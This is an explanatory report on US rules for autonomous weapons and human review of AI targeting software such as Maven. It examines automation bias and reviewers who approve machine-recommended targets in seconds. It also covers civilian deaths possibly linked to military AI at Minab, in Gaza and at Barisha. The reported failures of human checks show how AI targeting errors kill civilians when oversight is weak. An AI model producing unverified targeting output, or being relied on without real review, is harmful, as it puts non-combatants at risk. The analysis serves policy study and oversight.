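Rules on human judgment are supposed to ensure that somebody can prevent a weapon's failure or stop it once it begins. The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which also sets the testing requirements for autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, though many people believe it does, and it hardly applies to the software that proposes targets to headquarters staff.

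### What "appropriate" judgment means

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the kind of war.

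The directive requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander may send an autonomous drone into an area after considering what it attacks and who else might be there. That can satisfy the directive even if nobody sees the target before the drone hits it. The Congressional Research Service states that the policy does not require manual control and that the United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

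In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This may describe how American forces behave, but the directive does not require it. Scharre is therefore right that a human in the loop is not official policy. The difference matters because a commander can change a practice quickly.

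The standard still sets some specific requirements. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions off. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or request new instructions. If this safeguard works, it limits the damage an unsupervised weapon can do.

### Which weapons need senior review

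Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, once before development and again before fielding. This requirement depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so the same drone can need review for one use but not for another.

| Use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator marks one rocket launcher, and the drone follows it after losing radio contact | No, the drone is semi-autonomous |
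| An operator selects a particular column of launchers, and the drone picks one to hit | No, the column is a "specific target group" |
| The drone searches an area and attacks any launcher it finds | Yes |
| A supervised system shoots down missiles approaching a staffed base | No, local defence is exempt |
| Headquarters software finds a launcher, and an officer orders a strike | No, the software is not a weapon |

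Two further exemptions cover supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment that attacks them, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and legal review and allow appropriate human judgment.

In the table's second row, much depends on what counts as a group. The Department of Defense expressly rules out a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) is therefore only partly right to argue that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrow a group must be, but it also describes a harder case. Reconnaissance finds a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual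 tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

The exemption for local defence matters more for the risk of a serious disaster. It is needed because nobody can approve each shot when dozens of missiles arrive at once. But it probably covers air defences like the Patriot in automatic mode, which have already shot down friendly aircraft. An air-defence missile fired by mistake can kill everyone aboard an airliner, many more people than a small drone is likely to kill by picking the wrong truck. Some of the weapons most capable of killing 100 people by mistake are therefore probably exempt from senior review.

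### One drone from proposal to use

Suppose a company proposes a drone that will search an area of 10 by 10 kilometres for rocket launchers and attack any it finds without asking. It would go through these steps:

1. **Early research.** The company builds and flies an experimental version. Senior review does not apply yet. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover this science and technology phase.
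2. **Approval for development.** Three officials must agree: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps the drone within its area and time limit, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.
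3. **Development and testing.** Engineers finish the drone, and testers try it against people playing an adaptive enemy.
4. **Approval for fielding.** The policy chief and the vice chairman decide again, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief. This time they need evidence from tests, trained operators, a finished legal review and a way to monitor changes that could make the drone fail. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly.
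5. **Use.** A commander chooses the area and the time, and an operator launches the drone. Nobody approves the particular launcher that it attacks.

The officials must review the drone again at both stages if the army later changes it, or how it is used, substantially enough to fall outside their earlier approval. For example, the army might change the algorithms, add fuel trucks to the targets, or use the drone in a city instead of a desert. The directive gives no measure of "substantial", so somebody has to decide whether the approval still covers a drone whose classifier was retrained overnight.

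Commanders must get that approval before turning an exempt weapon into one that needs review. This rule matters for drones that can already do more than they are allowed to. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. A commander who wanted to drop that step in a crisis would need no engineering changes, so the directive would be the main obstacle.

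### Waivers, and how often anyone uses the review

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The officials who may request a waiver are the three under secretaries and the vice chairman who would otherwise conduct the review. A waiver removes the senior approvals but not the separate requirements for testing and legal review. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not define urgency.

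Section 1061 of the defence policy act for 2026 adds some outside scrutiny by requiring the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though it may include a secret annex. They add that the Pentagon need not tell the committees if a waiver lasts longer than stated. The notice helps Congress object to a pattern of waivers, but it won't stop the first one, and a drone could do a lot of damage before the committees hear of it.

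Little public evidence shows how often officials have used the review. The Pentagon reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had ever gone through it. That could mean the policy discouraged such weapons, or that the exemptions and the research phase covered everything the military was building. Since the 2025 defence act, Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received waivers, but no public count has followed. An outside forecaster therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous weapon, and should give it only modest credit.

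### What is in force now

The latest published version of the directive dates from January 2023. In NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the policy every year.

Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and the Pentagon appears not to have publicly announced a finished version by early December. One could still exist, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about a change within 30 days, but not the public. However, the Pentagon did publish the 2012 and 2023 versions, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules in force.

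People who know the policy well disagree about how much change to expect from the revision. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum, and that the Pentagon had already announced the update. In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, to get an allied country to withdraw American access to its bases.

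The risk would rise most if the revision widened the exemptions or made waivers routine. Rewording the definitions would matter less. A revision could also make the rules stricter by extending them to targeting software. Gallego's questions covered this software, among other subjects, according to *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026).

### What Congress may add

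Because the directive is only a Pentagon policy, a secretary of defense can rewrite it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense policy bill for 2027 would turn much of it into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

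Those records could be valuable after a disaster, because the contribution test is hard to apply when nobody outside the headquarters knows what the software recommended. A log would at least show the recommendation, but only to people with permission to read it.

The bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, NOTUS reports, but it doesn't define that judgment. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour might meet the requirement. The committee would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

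The looser House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the commander or operator responsible for each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not mention the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. None of this is law yet. The Senate voted in September against taking up the bill, and Congress had still not finished it in early December.

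### Software that leaves the decision to a person

When an officer approves a target that Maven has proposed, neither the software nor the missile needs senior review. The software is not a weapon, and a missile that flies to a chosen place is at most semi-autonomous. The rules cover machines that replace the human decision, so nobody evades them when a person formally makes that decision.

Software companies are widening this gap. Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out several steps and offer commanders courses of action. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall under the directive. An agent might choose the targets, match them with weapons and draft the orders for a person to approve with one signature, and each missile would still count as semi-autonomous.

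The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI cover decision-support software, but few people are available to apply them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO reported in October that AI projects did not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely. Eisner (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and seeing through camouflage, where a mistake could lead directly to a wrongful strike.

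### Why people approve wrong targets

In a system like Maven, protection comes from the person who reviews its proposals. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens that protection.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that alerted them to important events. The computer was usually right but occasionally missed an event that the instruments showed. Students with the computer overlooked about 41% of the events it missed, compared with about 3% for students without it. Some students with the computer also followed its wrong instructions, although they knew the instruments contradicting it were fully reliable.

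Training does not fully prevent people from trusting faulty automation. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, nearly every airline pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. In later experiments, the same group found that adding a second crew member did not reduce such errors, but that people made fewer when they knew they would be held accountable for their accuracy. If that holds for targeting, requiring a second person to approve each strike may help less than investigating mistaken strikes and telling the reviewers what went wrong.

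Colin Holbrook and colleagues describe a newer experiment that comes closer to war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They briefly showed people a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. The participants then saw one of the images again without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in roughly two thirds of cases. Their decisions were right about 70% of the time before the advice and about half the time after it.

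Review is useful only when the reviewer disagrees with the software, and that is when Holbrook's participants tended to defer to it. But they were not trained targeters, and they could not look at the image again, as an analyst can. Deferring to advice makes more sense when people have only their memory to rely on. The experiment shows that people can be far too willing to trust a machine about killing, but it does not measure how often real reviewers miss errors.

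People also differ in how much they defer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without advice. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. An army that rapidly gives targeting software to tens of thousands of new users is likely to have many who know only a little about AI.

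### Seconds per target

Reviewers also need time to disagree. If they do nothing else, the average time they can spend on each target is:

*seconds per target = 86,400 × reviewers on duty ÷ targets per day*

In the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, 20 people matched the 2003 targeting cell. If they worked in three shifts, about seven would be on duty at any moment. Each target would get about ten minutes of one person's time at 1,000 targets a day, and two minutes at 5,000, Maven's reported capacity. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take about 35 people on duty around the clock, or more than 100 in all.

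These are averages for an invented staff, and they may be too pessimistic for the start of a planned war, when analysts have had months to check fixed targets. Analysts have the least time for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a launcher that may drive away. One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that during the war in Gaza he had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system marked as a militant. Israel's military replied that its analysts must examine every target independently. In 20 seconds, an analyst can check whether a name and an address match but can't find out who else is in the building.

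In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses raised the same concern before Congress on 16 September 2026. They argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped. The hearing followed the strike on the school in Minab, in which reviewers had apparently let outdated information through.

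The Pentagon used to employ specialists to slow this process down where civilians were at risk. In his 2022 plan on civilian harm, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin created a centre for civilian protection and told commands to guard against misidentifying targets, including when staff see what they expect to see. Hegseth's cuts to that centre and to Central Command's casualty team removed people who could question a target before a strike and others who could find out afterwards that it was wrong. The one assessor left at Central Command cannot investigate thousands of strikes, so a fault in the software or its data can cause errors for longer.

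### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over these rules concerned fully autonomous weapons rather than the software already in use. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces the dispute to questions Anthropic reportedly asked about the military's use of Claude. The military had reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials feared the company might try to restrict uses it objected to, so they asked Anthropic and other suppliers to allow use for "all lawful purposes".

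Anthropic was willing to relax its terms, but not its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. US policy does not ban such weapons, so Anthropic's limit was stricter than the government's rules.

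The Pentagon's case concerns who decides how the military uses AI. Its officials hold that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. A commander who depends on a model cannot plan an operation if the supplier may object halfway through, and voters did not elect Anthropic to set limits on American force. These are serious reasons to want clear terms in advance, but they do not answer Amodei's point about the technology's reliability, because AI can be unreliable even when its use is lawful.

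The courts had not settled the matter by late April. A district court blocked the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused the company's request to suspend them, which the Congressional Research Service interprets as undoing the earlier ruling. NSPM-11 then applied the government's position more widely. Agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. They must also ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This protects troops from losing a system in battle, but it could also delay a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault and wants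 to switch the model off.

The outcome of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon matters less to which sector causes the first serious disaster than the publicity suggests. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's two limits allowed it to supply models that help staff plan strikes for a person to approve. Even if Anthropic had won completely, Claude could still have contributed to a mistaken strike through Maven.

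### Other countries and the UN talks

No treaty specifically bans or regulates autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control a person must have.

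The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. About 30 countries want a complete ban, while the United States opposes one and argues that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties. The UN had called for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but by July governments still disagreed about how to define them.

By November 2024, 58 states supported a separate American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It covers military AI more broadly, including decision-support systems, but it is voluntary, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. Ukrainian intelligence says that by February 2025 Russia had deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator.

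## Deaths linked to military AI so far

Military AI may already have contributed to a serious disaster. The US missile strike on a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children, well above the threshold of 100 deaths. Whether AI materially contributed is less clear, partly because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

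### How the school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in a building that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reproduces an image from December 2025 that shows people standing in front of the building.

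American target records were not updated to reflect changes at the Minab site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns an office to update each entry, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them, but in a separate intelligence tool with no link to the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times and nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

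The old entry reached US Central Command with a code that marked the building as a military target, and officers there used the entry to set the coordinates for the strike. They were supposed to check older entries against recent imagery. The Pentagon had built alerts into its target-development software to tell staff when to recheck intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

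Other safeguards were weak or missing. Planners had added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the attack, and three people who know the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again. Vetting is an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it before the war. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the civilian protection centre, said in an Associated Press investigation that Hegseth's cuts to the centre also stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

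Maven was a step between the database and the officers. In March, the Washington Post's sources described only its general role in suggesting and ranking the campaign's targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that people involved in the Pentagon inquiry said Maven had included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

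That Saturday was a school day. When news arrived that Tehran was being bombed, the teachers began phoning parents to collect their children, so some parents were at the school when the missiles hit. At 10:15 Iran's state media announced that all schools were closing. The local governor said the strike happened at about 10:45. Explosions damaged at least five buildings in the compound. The Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit the school, though a UN fact-finding mission counted two.

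The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). This rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base next door. The missiles' guidance worked, but the attackers misidentified the building.

### The death toll

The most widely quoted death toll, 168, comes from Iranian state media. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, made the most careful count. It spent months checking names and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents.

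| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 |
| Iranian state media, total reported soon after the strike | 168 |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen cites them | 182 |

*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports the prosecutor's figure. The highest figure consists of 168 children and 14 adults, so someone may have mistaken the original total for the number of children. The UN mission and Airwars give the same total and the same number of children, so they may have used the same list of names and should not count as two independent confirmations.

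The differences between the death toll estimates don't affect the classification, because even the first estimate was above 100. It came from doctors at the local hospital, who had at least 108 bodies by the end of the day and thought they were undercounting.

### Analysts' error or reliance on software

According to the first explanations, people were at fault. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who pointed out that the Guard's base was a fixed site, probably on a list that American analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. People would have rechecked the entry 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite images with old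 ones.

Albergotti's sources thought AI might have prevented the strike. Computer vision can compare two satellite images pixel by pixel and flag a new wall or entrance. An internet search might also have found the school, which Reuters located in Iranian business listings. Officials briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

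Bloomberg's account in September gave AI a larger role. According to the summary of that account in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the inquiry found four failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed schedules and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes adds that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

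In both accounts, people failed to correct the database. The accounts differ on what happened next, and Bloomberg's sources were in a better position to know. Albergotti published 18 days after the strike, and much of that article describes what reviewers would normally have done. Bloomberg spoke to people involved in the inquiry, months after an officer from outside Central Command had reportedly submitted the inquiry's first version in April. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives Bloomberg's account some support. Klare still considered AI's role unclear in May, but reported that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, staff had added the school to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision.

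The later account also warrants caution, because its sources are anonymous and officers who ignored warnings benefit if software shares the blame. The DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence in detail after a notable strike, but nobody had ordered such a review by early July.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that the fault lies in how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not AI took part. This is persuasive about responsibility, because the Pentagon chose the software, the schedule and the number of people checking. But the strike can pass the contribution test even if the Pentagon deserves all the blame.

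### Minab under the four tests

The strike easily meets the criterion that military AI was used. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the AI system Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

AI probably contributed to the strike. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff who would otherwise have questioned the database entry accepted it because Maven had recommended it. The main counterargument is that people also trust old databases without AI. In 1999, the CIA gave the US military faulty data based on outdated maps. Military planners assumed the agency had checked it, and the resulting strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people.

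AI may also have contributed to the deaths by speeding up the strikes. CSIS estimates that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day were ten times as many as American forces could have hit before Maven, although Manson cautions that AI was not necessarily the reason. Because Iran closed its schools that morning, a strike on the same building a day later would probably have killed far fewer people, perhaps nobody. AI's contribution therefore depends partly on whether a slower staff would still have struck the site in the first hours of the war.

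If a staff without Maven would have had a 50% chance of striking Minab, the software doubled the risk to the children. If the chance would have been 95%, because the Guard's navy was a high priority and the plans were old, the software's speed made almost no difference. The 50% figure seems somewhat closer, since a force that can strike only 100 targets on the first day has to leave most of its list for later. But no published evidence shows where Minab would have ranked on a shorter list.

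**Wrong output.** It is less certain that the strike meets this test. If Maven recommended striking a school as a military site, that was plainly a wrong output. The objection is that the software may only have passed on an entry that people had failed to correct, as a printed list would have. It is also unclear which part of Maven produced any such recommendation. The strike meets the test if an AI model ranked the site highly, but not if an ordinary database search put it on the screen.

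Without approval, the strike would not have gone ahead. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people always make the final decision to shoot. A three-star commander usually gives this approval, but the name of the person who approved this target is not public.

Minab therefore probably counts as a serious AI disaster under the working definition. A forecaster who requires the AI itself to have malfunctioned could reasonably exclude it until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

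### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army knew roughly how often its software was wrong and used it in Gaza anyway. At Minab, by contrast, nobody is known to have decided in advance that a certain number of schools could be hit by mistake.

The officers described two systems to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in +972 Magazine in 2023 and 2024. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

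Before relying on Lavender, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then allowed officers to use its lists widely. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a death toll, but it indicates how much error the officers were prepared to tolerate.

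The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each person mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. This would catch some mistakes, such as when a militant had given his phone to his wife, but it would miss a male police officer or aid worker whose habits resembled a militant's, or a man who shared a militant's name. At 20 seconds per person, one analyst could go through all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

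Misidentified targets were probably not the main cause of civilian deaths. The officers said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in some strikes on senior commanders. It often attacked the men at home, after another program alerted it that they had arrived.

Suppose the army carries out 100 such strikes, each kills 15 bystanders, and ten of the targets are not militants. The strikes kill 1,500 bystanders and ten misidentified men. A perfect classifier would have prevented the ten mistaken strikes and saved 160 people, but 1,350 bystanders would still have died. In this example, the limit on bystanders affects the death toll much more than the classifier's accuracy. AI still affects the total because it supplies so many targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's military, said a new system had produced 100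 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas intelligence staff had previously found about 50 a year.

Israel's military denies much of this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom officers may attack, and says it uses no AI system to identify militants. It also says that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians in every case. Abraham's sources are anonymous but numerous, and they had used the systems themselves. Their account of what officers did under pressure could be true even if the written rules were stricter. Outsiders cannot check the 90% figure or connect most individual deaths to either system.

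One strike in Gaza has a more specific link to AI. In April 2025 Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer reported in The New York Times that Israeli intelligence had struggled to find Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, until it used an AI audio tool to estimate where he was calling from. On 31 October 2023 the air force bombed that area, in the Jabalia refugee camp, killing Biari and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians.

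If the report is right, the Jabalia strike probably passes the contribution test, because the army could not have attacked Biari there without locating him. It fails the wrong-output test because the tool apparently found the right man. The civilians were not the target, so their deaths count under the working definition even if the army expected some of them. A forecaster who includes deaths that a commander knowingly accepted should date the first serious AI disaster to 2023, more than two years before Minab.

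Lavender's errors could also qualify as a series if a single fault led to the deaths of 100 misidentified people within a month. The sources' figures make such a toll plausible, but no public list shows who died because of a false label or what caused the error.

### The car in Barisha

Software can also contribute to deaths by correctly detecting something that people overlooked. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. That night, a Syrian farm worker named Barakat was travelling home through the village with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound, about 300 metres away. Maven's software detected their car, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the car, killing both friends and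 blowing off Barakat's right arm.

Barakat says he and his friends had been working at an olive press, so the commander probably mistook civilians for fighters. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, describes the case and draws on Manson's book for Maven's role in it.

The Barisha case passes the use test and, if Manson's account is right, the contribution test, because an attack would have been much less likely if nobody had noticed the car. It probably fails the wrong-output test, because the vehicle was real and nothing in the account suggests that the software, rather than a person, labelled its passengers as fighters.

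In Manson's example of the shepherd, the same ability to spot things quickly would have helped to protect a civilian, because an unexpected person near a fixed target is a reason to delay the strike. During a raid, however, operators are watching for enemy reinforcements and can mistake an unexpected car for them, so better detection gives a nervous commander more potential targets.

The Barisha strike killed two people, which is far below the threshold. It matters more as evidence that other cases may remain unknown. Barakat told his story to the American broadcaster NPR within weeks, but the public learned of Maven's role in the strike only in 2026. Other strikes from the same years may have involved the software without anyone outside the military knowing, so the short list of documented cases should not reassure a forecaster much.

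### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has also looked for a pattern across many strikes. According to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

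| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the additional strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

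That pattern would result if targeting software made strikes easier to order without making them safer, but looser rules would also produce it. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. After the change, they could attack more often and take greater risks in each strike, whatever software they had.

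The dates also make the comparison harder, because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore includes 15 months under strict rules and nine under loose ones. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be more informative. If strikes had already surged by autumn 2017, Maven could not have started the surge.

Chance could also explain part of the difference. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true rate of harmful strikes had not changed, a gap this large would still appear about one time in four. Reporting may also have varied, because Airwars relies on public accounts from places few journalists can reach.

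The largest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Maven may have been used in only some of the 153, and the published totals don't separate those from the rest. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that establishing AI's role across enough cases is nearly impossible. The claim that the analysis found no evidence of reduced harm is therefore correct but weak, because so much else was changing that the figures could equally have masked an improvement or a deterioration.

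Even if Maven caused the whole increase, the 79 deaths in Somalia would not count as a serious AI disaster, because they number fewer than 100 and came from many separate strikes over two years.

### Autonomous weapons in Libya and Ukraine

A person has approved the attack in every case with known victims. The best-known possible exception is the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, had hunted down convoys of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli in 2020. The panel wrote that such systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

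Many news reports described this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in particular, or that the drones had operated autonomously during those attacks. STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The panel may have described the drone's abilities correctly even if its operators never used it autonomously in Libya.

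Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a death in Ukraine caused by a weapon that chose its own target, but the evidence that such attacks have happened is stronger there than in Libya. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drones had already attacked Russian vehicles without human control, on a small scale. Ukrainian intelligence attributes the same ability to Russia's V2U drone. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Air Force Times leave the final decision to a person because they consider the risk to civilians too high.

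Such deaths would be hard to confirm even if they were common, because investigators would need the drone's log or its operator's testimony, and neither army has much reason to provide them.

These cases are less relevant to the first serious disaster than their fame suggests, because the working definition excludes enemy soldiers whom the user meant to kill, and one small drone will rarely kill 100 people. A faulty update across a large fleet could kill that many, but there is no public record of such an update.

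### The cases compared

The verdicts for Minab, Gaza and Barisha assume that the reporting on AI's role is accurate.

| Case | Deaths | AI's role | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, Iran, 2026 | 156 to 182, with 157 named | Maven reportedly recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much | Use, probably contribution, possibly wrong output |
| Jabalia, Gaza, 2023 | More than 125 civilians | An audio tool helped to locate a Hamas commander | Use, probably contribution |
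| Lavender and the Gospel, Gaza, from 2023 | No reliable count | Lavender marked people and the Gospel recommended buildings | Use and probably contribution for many strikes, wrong output for some |
| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | 2 | Maven detected a car that people had missed | Use, contribution |
| Somalia, 2017 to 2019 | At least 79, in 153 alleged strikes | Maven was available, but its role in each strike is unknown | None established for any particular strike |
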